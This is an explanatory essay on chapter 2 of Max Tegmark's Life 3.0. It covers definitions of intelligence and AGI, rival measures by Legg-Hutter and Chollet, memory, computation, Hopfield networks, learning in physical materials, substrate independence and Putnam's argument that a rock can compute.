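# Chapter 2 of Max Tegmark's Life 3.0: how matter can remember, compute and learn

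## The chapter's purpose and its definition of intelligence

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2017 popular science book by Max Tegmark. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which supports research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The book's second chapter, "Matter Turns Intelligent", has four parts, on intelligence, memory, computation and learning. Tegmark argues that remembering, computing and learning depend on how matter is arranged and hardly at all on what kind of matter it is, so intelligence need not be biological.

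Tegmark defines life "very broadly", as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, in a passage that Science Friday reprinted as *The Third Stage Of Life?*. The book's title comes from his classification of life by how much of itself it can design. Bacteria (Life 1.0) have bodies and behaviour that evolved. Humans (Life 2.0) have evolved bodies but design much of their "software", for instance by learning French. Life 3.0 would also design its hardware.

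Most of the book is about what might happen if something like Life 3.0 arrived. Chapter 4 covers an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves faster and faster, chapter 5 covers the following ten thousand years, and chapter 6 covers the settlement of space. Tegmark knows that many readers will find this absurd, and he explains in chapter 1 that chapters 2 and 3 are there to show newcomers why they can't dismiss chapters 4 to 6 as impossible science fiction. He tells AI researchers that they may skip all of chapter 2 except its definitions. Tegmark therefore only needs to make machine intelligence look possible in chapter 2, not show that anyone will build it soon, or how.

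Tegmark had already published the central idea in *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014), a New Scientist article based on a more technical paper. He asked there what distinguishes matter that has experiences from matter that has none. To make it plausible that the kind of atom doesn't matter, he pointed to waves, which can cross any liquid, and to Alan Turing's proof that all sufficiently advanced computers can simulate one another. He wrote that a video game character could not tell whether her world ran on a Mac or a PC.

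Three years later the website Edge asked its contributors which scientific concept ought to be more widely known. Tegmark (2017) answered with *Substrate-Independence*, a substrate being the physical stuff in which a pattern occurs. The essay reuses the waves and the game character, but its main conclusion is now about intelligence, which "doesn't require flesh, blood or carbon atoms". Chapter 2 repeats much of the essay's wording, including the surfer who cares about the height of a wave and not about its molecules. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book for New Left Review, credits the term "substrate-independence" to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The essay ends by extending the idea to consciousness, which Tegmark calls "substrate-independent twice over", but the book leaves consciousness for its closing chapters. This makes chapter 2 easier to defend, since a reader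 can accept it and still doubt that any machine feels anything.

### The ability to accomplish complex goals

Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". In an interview for a university podcast, Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, he said he likes the definition because it is "really broad". It doesn't mention brains, bodies, consciousness or understanding, so it leaves open the possibility of machine intelligence, which a narrower definition might have ruled out. But the definition doesn't establish that a machine can accomplish every complex goal a person can, so Tegmark has to argue for that in the rest of the chapter.

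Tegmark doesn't say how complex a goal must be to count as "complex". Most people would call a thermostat's goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees simple, but he draws no line between a thermostat and a chess computer. Borderline cases are only a small problem for his definition, because ability comes in degrees.

Tegmark also uses a minimal definition of "goal", by which a thing has a goal if its behaviour is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause. A chess program has the goal of winning because it is easier to predict by assuming that it will try to win than by tracing the currents in its circuits. By this definition, complex tasks don't require inner motivation, although SuperSummary's study guide *Life 3.0* takes Tegmark to mean that they require motivation as well as intelligence.

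Tegmark's definition also doesn't depend on whether the goals are good. Other things equal, a system that is superb at designing poisons is as intelligent as one that is superb at designing antidotes. Tegmark needs to separate intelligence from a sense of what is worth doing, though some readers will feel that real intelligence includes it. He later worries about machines that are very capable and have the wrong aims, and if the definition included wisdom, an intelligent machine with the wrong aims would be a contradiction in terms.

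In Tegmark's account, intelligence varies in breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. DQN, a program from the AI company DeepMind, was somewhat broader. It learned 49 arcade games and beat its human testers on more than half of them, according to *When Machines Run Amok*, the Wall Street Journal's review of the book (Rose, 2017). A child, given time, can get fairly good at almost anything. Tegmark defines "general intelligence" as the ability to accomplish virtually any goal, including learning. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) only for AI that can accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans.

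### When one system is more intelligent than another

Different goals require different abilities, so it isn't obvious how to compare two systems that excel at different things. Tegmark considers system A more intelligent than system B if and only if A is at least as good as B at every goal and better at one or more.

Suppose three systems have these (invented) scores out of ten:

| System | Chess | Go | Translation |
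|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 5 |

C is more intelligent than A because it ties A at chess and does better at Go and translation. C is also more intelligent than B. A and B can't be ranked against each other, even as equals, because A is better at chess and B is better at Go.

One could force a ranking of A and B by adding up their scores, which puts B ahead by 14 to 12. If chess counts double, however, A wins by 21 to 17. The order of A and B depends on how much someone cares about chess, while C comes first under any positive weights. The rule ranks two systems only when every possible weighting of the goals would put them in the same order.

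The rule's drawback is that it ranks very few pairs. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster than any mathematician, so under the rule the mathematician isn't more intelligent than the calculator. Tegmark can answer that the mathematician's intelligence is far broader, which is surely what people have in mind. But measuring breadth requires counting goals, and it's unclear how to count them. Chess, for example, could be one goal or one for each opening.

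The definition of AGI applies the first half of the same rule, requiring a system to do every cognitive task at least as well as humans. Taken literally, this excludes a system that is worse than people at one ordinary mental task, even if it surpasses them at everything else.

Tegmark later co-authored *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which uses a more forgiving measure. The paper defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, gives each a weight of 10%, and adds up the results. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. The 2017 rule would have ranked them in the same order, because GPT-5 was ahead on seven of the ten abilities and level on the other three, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

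Equal weights cause trouble when each of two systems is better than the other at some abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on processing speed and 0% on storing long-term memories. Its speed earns it nine points towards AGI, although one may doubt that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. GPT-5 did in fact score zero on long-term storage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, counts it in favour of the ten-part scheme that psychologists settled the list beforehand, so nobody can quietly drop the abilities that a system lacks. But this doesn't justify weighting the abilities equally, which is the sort of choice that Tegmark's original rule avoids.

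### Two rival definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had tried to settle the weights on principle ten years before Tegmark's book. For Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and the goal is to collect reward. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

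Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts for about a thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits for about a millionth. Simple environments dominate the total, and success at one complicated task adds next to nothing.

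Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten the learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it would pick up simple regularities in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue would be useless, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher. Tegmark's rule doesn't rank the two, because Deep Blue is better at chess.

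The two approaches conflict less than it seems. If each of Tegmark's goals is an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense, then a system that outranks another by his rule also has the higher Υ, since every weight is positive. Legg and Hutter's measure also ranks the pairs that Tegmark's rule leaves unranked, which is useful for comparing learning algorithms on a single scale. Their measure has two difficulties, both of which they acknowledge. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Υ is a definition and not a test. The length of the shortest program also depends on the machine that runs it, so a different reference machine can reverse the order of two agents. They expect this effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and reasonable machines, but Tegmark could fairly say that the weights are still arbitrary because they depend on the choice of machine.

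François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to judging intelligence by skill at tasks, as both definitions do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that such skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. We can rightly infer intelligence when a person plays chess well, since nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with a general ability that also works for other tasks. We can't infer the same of a machine that reached that level through built-in knowledge or unlimited data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Suppose two chess programs play equally well, but one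 needed ten thousand practice games and the other a hundred million. They tie at chess under Tegmark's definition, but under Chollet's the program that needed fewer games is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge.

Tegmark has a partial reply, because he counts learning among the goals. The table can include a column for "master an unfamiliar game within a hundred tries", and the quick learner will be ahead there. Chollet could answer that only such columns measure intelligence, and that the chess column measures just skill at chess. Which definition is better depends on its purpose. Tegmark wants to know what machines may one day do to the world, and a machine that can run a company or design a weapon matters just as much if its skill came from training on large amounts of data. Chollet himself grants that performance at a task is the right measure when the task is all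 one wants. His approach is better for predicting whether a system will cope with situations its makers never planned for.

Legg and Hutter partly agree with Chollet. Their measure rewards an agent that learns quickly from few observations, but it does not penalize one for using a lot of computation. They remark that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They would even accept a gigantic look-up table of prepared answers as intelligent, provided that it worked across a wide range of environments. This is their main disagreement with Chollet, since all of the table's skill is supplied in advance.

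Chollet's paper came with a set of visual puzzles meant to test how well a system handles novelty. A successor, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the test taker in unfamiliar game-like environments and compares the number of actions it needs on first exposure with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, though only with a special test setup. The action count measures how fast a system learns during the test but leaves out the enormous training beforehand, so these scores don't fully answer Chollet's complaint about skill gained through heavy training. They do make it hard to maintain that current AI has skills but can't pick up new ones.

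### What the reviewers made of it

The book received good reviews in 2017. In Nature, the AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote that he was "unlikely to disagree strongly with the premise", and in Science, Haym Hirsh called it "a highly readable book". Both comments are about the book as a whole.

Reviews in the general press covered Chapter 2 only briefly. Rose gives it one sentence, calling Tegmark's explanation of how circuitry or a brain could produce thought "both elegant and enlightening". Rose's complaint is about the later scenarios, which Tegmark neither champions nor refutes. Dan Falk, in Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, quotes the chapter's line that the pattern matters and the particles don't. He adds that "some thinkers would object" to seeing the brain as a computing machine, but doesn't say who or why. Keating (2018), in *The dangerous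 allure of advanced AI*, a review for Physics Today, covers the chapter's material in half a sentence about the history of computing and AI. He spends more time on the definition of life, complaining that it would include a thermostat. That seems to be a mistake, because Tegmark requires that a living thing replicate, and thermostats don't. None of the three reviewers discusses the definition of intelligence.

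In his review, Impett argues directly with the chapter. He sets out its two main results about computation: one simple kind of circuit element is enough to build any logic circuit, and any computer with a certain minimum of abilities can simulate any other, given unlimited time and memory. He calls both elegant and disputes neither, but he objects to the step from them to an intelligence that "needs no body, only an internet connection". He writes that no AI researcher would contest Turing's proof, yet many would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything in it. The distinction is sound, because Turing's result is about what a machine can compute from the information it has, while Impett is asking how it would get that information.

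## How matter can remember, compute and learn

Tegmark begins with memory because he defines a computation as the transformation of one memory state into another. He later presents two results about computation, both of which Impett accepts.

### Memory

Tegmark describes a memory device as anything that can be in many different long-lived states. His example is a ball on a hilly surface with 16 valleys. Once the ball has rolled into a valley and stopped, its position can record any number from 1 to 16. That is four bits of information, because four yes-or-no choices have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Four balls, each on its own surface with two valleys, would store the same amount.

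The memory lasts because of the hills between the valleys. A ball nudged partway up a slope rolls back, so the stored number changes only if a push has enough energy to get the ball over the top. Physicists describe systems without actual hills using the same picture, called an energy landscape, in which height represents energy and position represents the arrangement of the system's parts. A name engraved on a gold ring survives for years because reshaping gold takes a lot of energy, while a name drawn on the surface of a pond disappears within a second.

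A memory lasts longer when the hills around its valleys are higher. When heat causes the disturbances, the expected time before the system escapes from a valley grows roughly as exp(ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the height of the hill, or energy barrier, and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. A memory with a barrier of 40 kT therefore lasts about 500 million times as long as one with a barrier of 20 kT. Higher barriers can also make a memory harder to write to. Changing a spot on a hard drive takes much less energy than engraving gold, which is one reason engineers prefer hard drives.

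To be a memory of something, a long-lived state must also depend on that thing. An atlas contains information about the world because its ink would be in different places if the continents were. A heap of gravel has a vast number of stable arrangements, but it holds no record of the continents unless something made its arrangement depend on them.

A computer finds a stored item by its address, much as one might ask for the fifth book on the top shelf. People usually recall by association, so that "to be or not" brings back the rest of the line. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed how a network of simple artificial neurons could do this. Each neuron in a Hopfield network is in one of two states, here +1 or −1, and a weight w_ij connects each pair of neurons i and j. To update neuron i, one multiplies the state of every other neuron by its weight and adds up the results. The neuron becomes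 +1 if this sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The network's energy is

E = −Σ w_ij · s_i · s_j

where s_i is the state of neuron i and the sum includes each pair once.

A network of four neurons can store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) if each weight is the product of the two entries it connects. The weights are then w₁₂ = −1, w₁₃ = +1, w₁₄ = −1, w₂₃ = −1, w₂₄ = +1 and w₃₄ = −1. Suppose the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, +1, −1), in which the second entry is wrong.

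| Neuron | Starting state | Weighted sum | State if updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the second neuron changes, which restores the pattern. At the start, three of the six pairs contribute +1 to the energy and three contribute −1, so E = 0. Afterwards all six contribute −1, so E = −6. In general, flipping a neuron changes the energy by minus its weighted sum times the change in its state, here −(−3) × (−2) = −6. The rule only flips a neuron towards the sign of its sum, so the energy can't rise, and the network moves to lower energy until it settles. But the mirror image (−1, +1, −1, +1) also has an energy of −6, and a start with three wrong entries would lead there.

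To store several patterns, one adds up their products in each weight, which makes the patterns interfere with each other. With N neurons and P random patterns, the wanted pattern contributes about N to a weighted sum, and the others contribute noise of about √(PN). Tegmark writes that a network can store up to 138 memories per thousand neurons "without causing major confusion". At that limit, the noise is about 37% of the signal. A thousand neurons have 499,500 connections, so the network uses more than three connections for every bit it stores. Hopfield's 1982 paper used a smaller network of 30 neurons with 435 connections, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024).

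The Academy published that account when Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. It explains the network with the same ball and valleys as Tegmark and credits the comparison to Hopfield. The mathematics also applies to systems other than neurons. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews its use in modeling molecules that assemble themselves and cells that settle into different types.

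### Computation

A gold ring can store information but doesn't compute, because nothing in it changes. Tegmark concludes that the atoms of a computing system must be less ordered than those of a rigid solid. This can't be quite right, since a silicon chip is a rigid crystal. Only whatever carries the bits has to move, and in a chip that is electric charge. But Tegmark's main requirement is sound: if the system starts in a state that represents the input and then evolves according to the laws of physics, its final state must represent the desired output.

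His first example is the NAND gate, which takes two bits and outputs 0 only when both are 1.

| A | B | A NAND B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

One can build a NAND gate by connecting two switches in series with a battery and an electromagnet. Current flows only if both switches are closed, and the magnet then pulls a third switch open. If closed means 1 and open means 0, the state of the third switch is the NAND of the first two. Chips use transistors to perform the same operation.

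NAND gates alone can replace the other basic logic gates:

- NOT A = A NAND A
- A AND B = NOT (A NAND B)
- A OR B = (NOT A) NAND (NOT B)

AND, OR and NOT are enough to compute any finite table of inputs and outputs. For example, XOR, which means "one or the other but not both", outputs 1 in two rows of its table, the row where A = 1 and B = 0 and the row where A = 0 and B = 1. Building an AND for each of these rows and joining the two with an OR gives (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B). The same method works for every such table.

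Tegmark puts this more strongly, writing that NAND gates can implement "any well-defined function", meaning any function that a computer with unlimited time and memory could compute. But a fixed circuit without feedback has a fixed number of inputs, so it can compute only a finite function. The multiplier drawn in the chapter takes two four-bit numbers, so it can't multiply 16 by 16. A bigger circuit could multiply longer numbers, but no single circuit of this kind could multiply numbers of every length.

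Alan Turing's machine of 1936 overcomes this with memory. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. A computer that can do this is universal. NAND gates can supply memory too, because two of them that feed their outputs into each other have two stable states and can hold a bit. But a laptop has finite memory, so it would be truly universal only with unlimited storage. Turing and Alonzo Church proved that even a machine with unlimited memory can't compute everything.

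Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli coined the word "computronium" at MIT for a material that can carry out any computation. Tegmark's examples include networks of NAND gates, networks of neurons, and cellular automata, which are grids of bits that update according to their neighbours. He says the material must have suitable building blocks that can be connected in any desired way.

Universality also leaves out size and speed. There are 2^(2^n) different functions from n bits to one bit, so specifying a typical one takes 2^n bits. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, point out that for n above 260 this is more bits than there are atoms in our universe. Suppose an electromagnetic switch works a hundred times a second and a transistor a billion times. A calculation that takes the transistors one second would take the switches almost four months,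 which is too slow for a machine that has to catch a ball or hold a conversation.

### Learning and the clay surface

In Tegmark's account, matter that learns must rearrange itself to get better at computing the desired function, "simply by obeying the laws of physics". A pocket calculator also obeys those laws, but it never improves, however often someone presses its square-root button. The rearrangement and the resulting improvement therefore distinguish learning, rather than obedience to physical laws.

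Tegmark's simplest example of matter learning is a flat surface of soft clay. Some maths enthusiasts repeatedly place a ball at their favourite numbers, and its weight gradually makes a valley at each one. Someone who later remembers only that π is about 3 can put the ball at 3 and watch it roll to 3.14159. He concludes that the clay has "learned to compute digits of numbers such as π".

By Tegmark's definitions, the clay arguably does learn to compute π. The ball's first and last positions are two memory states, so rolling from one to the other counts as a computation, and the clay does it better after training. But in the ordinary sense the clay stores π and doesn't compute it, because the ball only rolls to the nearest stored number. The enthusiasts had to know π already, and if they had believed it was 3.2, the ball would have settled at 3.2. By contrast, a program that adds up 4 × (1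 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) doesn't need to be given the digits and can produce ones its programmer has never seen.

At most, the clay can average the ball's positions. If the enthusiasts place the ball slightly wrong each time, the deepest point may end up closer to π than most of their attempts. In a small way, the clay then gets something from many examples that none of them contained, which is much nearer to what people want from machine learning.

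Hopfield's network stores its patterns in a similar way. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are repeatedly active together. In a Hopfield network this means adding s_i × s_j to each weight whenever a pattern appears, so a single exposure would produce the weights in the four-neuron example. Hebb's rule needs only the states of the two neurons a connection joins, so it is easy to imagine matter following it. But the rule has no target, so it strengthens whatever occurs together, whether or not this helps with a task.

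Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which measures the error between the output and a target, calculates how that error would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. For example, a network might have a single weight, w, and output w times its input. With w = 1 and an input of 2, it outputs 2. If the right answer is 6, the squared error is 16, and its slope with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises w to 1.8 and reduces the squared error to 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3.

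Backpropagation is an efficient way to calculate these slopes in a network with several layers, working backwards from the output. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that it could train networks with a hidden layer, meaning neurons between input and output, to do tasks that are impossible without one. XOR is the textbook example. The Academy's *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) notes that others had used the scheme earlier on related problems. Gradient descent and recall in a Hopfield network can both be pictured as rolling downhill, but on different landscapes. Recall changes the state of the neurons while the weights stay fixed, whereas gradient descent changes the weights.

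### Why networks of a feasible size work

Tegmark writes that simple neural networks can compute "any function arbitrarily accurately", citing 1989 proofs by George Cybenko and by Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. In their best-known form, these theorems apply to continuous functions whose inputs stay within a bounded range. Each neuron applies a fixed "activation function", such as an S-shaped curve, to a weighted sum of its inputs, and one hidden layer is enough. But the number of neurons needed may grow without limit as the required accuracy increases, and the proofs show only that good weights exist, not that training will find them.

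Tegmark adds in a footnote that almost any activation function will do as long as it isn't linear. That claim is too broad for a network with one hidden layer. If every hidden neuron squares its weighted sum, the output is always a quadratic, no matter how many neurons there are.

Tegmark takes the problem of size seriously. A greyscale image with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Specifying an arbitrary function that gives the probability that an image shows a cat would require a separate entry for each one. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters distinguish cats from dogs quite well. Lin and colleagues argue that this is partly because physics produces data with far simpler structure than an arbitrary function could have.

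One of their examples is a microphone that records air pressure at n moments. If the logarithm of a recording's probability is a polynomial that multiplies at most two pressures together, the polynomial has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 parameters, or 501,501 for a thousand moments. If each pressure interacts directly only with its neighbours in time, about 2,000 parameters remain. If the same rule holds at every moment, three are enough.

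Cats are a harder case because no short polynomial describes them. Lin and colleagues answer that an image forms in steps (an animal has a colour and a posture, light projects it onto a plane, a background surrounds it), and that a network with many layers can undo simple steps one at a time. They call their cat example "deliberately contrived" and say only that networks can plausibly implement each step efficiently. In the chapter, Tegmark is more confident and reports as a finding that the functions networks can handle closely match those that physics makes interesting to us.

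They prove that deep networks can multiply many numbers with far fewer neurons than shallow ones. Four neurons can multiply two numbers u and v to any desired accuracy, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv and any smoothly curved activation function is approximately quadratic over a small enough range. To multiply n numbers, a deep network multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 4n neurons. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2^n. For 20 numbers, that is about 80 neurons compared with at least 1,048,576.

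Even a second hidden layer can greatly reduce the number of neurons a network needs. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (Rolnick and Tegmark, 2017) extended the result to other polynomials and to networks of intermediate depth. With its construction, two hidden layers can multiply 16 numbers using 80 neurons, while one hidden layer would need 65,536. The first of the two layers multiplies four groups of four numbers, using 16 neurons for each group, and the second uses 16 more to multiply the four results.

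The exact counts require a smooth activation function. This rules out the popular "ramp" function, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, but other researchers have proved that depth has large advantages when networks with ramps compute certain other functions. The gap disappears if the inputs are bits, because a single neuron can multiply any number of bits by checking whether they are all 1.

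None of this explains how training finds the right weights. Lin and colleagues list "learnability" as a separate question and leave it aside. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the real question of interest is how a network that receives pixels finds a function that recognises dogs. It is fair to object that this remains unexplained, but that doesn't refute the argument about size, because training can find a small network that represents the function only if one exists.

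### Training physical systems

Most neural networks are simulations, in which software on a digital computer carries out the learning rule. Tegmark's clay suggests something more direct, a material that changes its own response. Researchers have built networks from light, springs, electronic materials and DNA, but in many of them an ordinary computer still does much of the training. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes three approaches:

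| Approach | What the material does | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | Runs the finished network | All of the training, on a simulated copy |
| Hybrid | Transforms the inputs | Part or all of the optimization |
| Learning in the material | Computes or approximates its own gradients, or follows a local rule | Less, and in some cases nothing |

The weakness of a digital twin is that it never quite matches the real device. Physics-aware training, a hybrid method, runs the real device to produce the output and uses a computer model only to estimate the slopes. Reservoir computing, another hybrid, leaves the material unchanged and trains only a final step that maps the material's states to the desired answers.

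Mechanical networks rely heavily on outside help to set their weights. In the designs that *Towards Engineering Material Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, these weights may be the stiffnesses of beams or the positions of levers. People set some by hand, and backpropagation-based methods set others.

However, springs can do more of the computation themselves. *In situ local learning of dynamic network materials* (2026) describes an existing method that obtains exact slopes from two measurements. For example, a spring of stiffness 2 stretches by 3 under a force of 6. If the target is 2, the error is 1, and a second force of that size stretches the spring by 0.5. The product of the two stretches, 1.5, is the rate at which half the squared error falls as the spring gets stiffer. In a network of many springs, the same product gives the right slope for each one, so the material does the hard part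 of backpropagation. Something still has to compare the output with the target and adjust the stiffnesses. The 2026 paper introduces a similar framework for materials whose parts keep moving, which had lacked a general rule.

Among electronic materials, tangles of nanowires or nanoparticles are the most like the clay. *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* (2025) explains that their conductance changes in response to the electrical signals they receive, so earlier signals affect how they respond to later ones. Fairly simple training schemes can make use of this without setting each connection separately.

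A DNA network can learn without a computer taking part in the learning step. *DNA Circuits That Learn* (Huang and Noh, 2025) describes an experiment by Cherry and Qian in which a DNA network did supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) entirely in a test tube. The network worked without enzymes, by strand displacement, in which one DNA strand attaches to another and pushes off a third. Training stored information about each class in the concentrations of molecules, which the network then used to classify new inputs in the same tube. People still designed the molecules and supplied the examples.

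Earlier DNA circuits could recognise patterns of 4 bits, and later 100 bits, according to *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning*. They couldn't implement negative weights, because a concentration can't fall below zero. Four of the six weights in the four-neuron Hopfield network above are negative, so such a circuit couldn't implement it directly.

*Environment-adaptive molecular neural networks enabled by heterogeneous threshold DNA neuron* describes another DNA network, which rearranges itself without learning from examples. It has 64 inputs and four hidden neurons, and more of its connections switch on as the solution becomes more acidic. Two of the neurons are partly connected at pH 7 and gain connections at pH 6, while the other two need even more acidic conditions. The designers fixed all of these thresholds in advance, so the network adapts to acidity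 in the way they chose.

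## Substrate independence and the argument that intelligence need not be biological

Transistors, springs and DNA strands can all carry out computations, although they have little in common physically. Tegmark therefore calls computation "substrate-independent", and he explains the term with sound waves. The standard equation for sound is

∂²p/∂t² = v² ∇²p

where p is the difference between the pressure at a point and its normal value, ∇²p measures how that difference compares with the ones nearby, and v is the speed of the wave. As Tegmark points out in the Edge essay, v is the only property of the gas that enters the equation. One can calculate how sound bends through a doorway or echoes off a wall without knowing what air is made of, and physicists used the equation before they had established that atoms exist.

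The gas does affect v, since sound travels at about 340 metres a second in air and about 1,000 in helium. The equation is also an approximation. Real sound gradually turns into heat, at a rate that depends on the humidity and the kinds of molecules in the air, and the equation fails for wavelengths shorter than the distance a molecule travels between collisions. Most details of a substrate may not matter for most purposes, but one has to study the particular case to find out which details matter for which purposes.

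Tegmark makes three points with the example. First, a wave needs some substrate, since there is no sound without a gas, but any gas will do. Second, the wave behaves independently of its substrate, crossing a lake while the water molecules mostly bob up and down. Third, we often care only about the wave, as a surfer does. Similarly, two programmers can hunt for a bug without discussing transistors.

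The history of computers supports him. By his estimate, the cost of computation has halved every couple of years for over a century, a total drop by a factor of a million million million. Over that time, engineers repeatedly replaced the technology inside computers without having to change the software.

### The argument and its weakest premise

Tegmark's argument about intelligence has three premises and a conclusion:

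1. Intelligence is a matter of information and computation.
2. Any universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. People can build universal computers out of non-living matter.
4. So no law of nature reserves intelligence for flesh and blood.

Turing proved the claim about universal computers, and the electronics industry has shown that people can build them, though with limited memory. But Tegmark gives no argument that intelligence is a matter of computation. He presents this as the "conventional wisdom" among AI researchers, in a passage that Impett quotes. Their agreement is weak evidence, because people who think intelligence requires flesh are less likely to become AI researchers.

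Tegmark's broad definition of intelligence makes it easier to defend the claim that intelligence need not be biological, since a machine doesn't have to work like a brain as long as its actions are equally effective. The claim would be false only if some human ability depended on a process that no computer could imitate or replace well enough. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, points out that brains may use continuous or random processes, which a digital computer can only approximate. But an approximation is usually enough to accomplish a goal. A robot that catches a ball only has to know where the ball will be to within a centimetre or so.

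Some direct evidence also supports substrate independence. *Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (2026) defends the idea by citing work that transferred the wiring diagrams of a worm and a fruit fly to robots or simulated bodies, which then behaved much like the animals. This is encouraging, but the worm has only 302 neurons, and similar behaviour in a few situations doesn't show that a machine could do everything a human brain does.

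Even if all the premises are true, they show only that non-biological intelligence is possible. Whether it is practical depends on cost, speed and materials. A universal computer could in principle play perfect chess by checking every line of play, but this would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. When non-biological intelligence will arrive also depends on what researchers discover and how hard they try. Tegmark treats these questions separately, and writes that we don't know how long machines will take to outdo us at all cognitive tasks, and that the answer may be "never".

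### Whether a rock can compute

In Tegmark's account, observers interpret a system's first state as the input and its last state as the output. This gives them a lot of freedom in deciding what the states represent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, with enough of this freedom, one can find any finite computation in almost any object.

In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir explains the trick with a rock and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, so let S0 be its complete state at 12:00, S1 its state at 12:01, and so on up to S6. Define A as "S0 or S2 or S4 or S6", and B as "S1 or S3 or S5". Between 12:00 and 12:06 the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the machine does. If the right computation were enough for a mind, it seems the rock would have one.

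David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends the computational view, replied that Putnam's standard for computation is too weak. To carry out a computation, an object must have a causal structure that matches all of the machine's rules, including those for situations that don't arise in a given run, and the rock matches only a single run. For a complex computation, the object must also have many distinct parts that affect one another in the same way as the parts of the computation. Very few objects meet these conditions for a complicated program.

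Chalmers's reply saves computation from triviality, but it doesn't always give one answer to the question of what a system computes. Shagrir describes a device that outputs more than 5 volts if both of its inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. What it computes depends on which voltages count as a 1:

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 1 means above 5 | If 1 means above 2.5 |
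|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 3 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The same device can be read as either an AND gate or an OR gate, and both readings are consistent with its causal structure. A large circuit of such devices could run two complicated programs at once.

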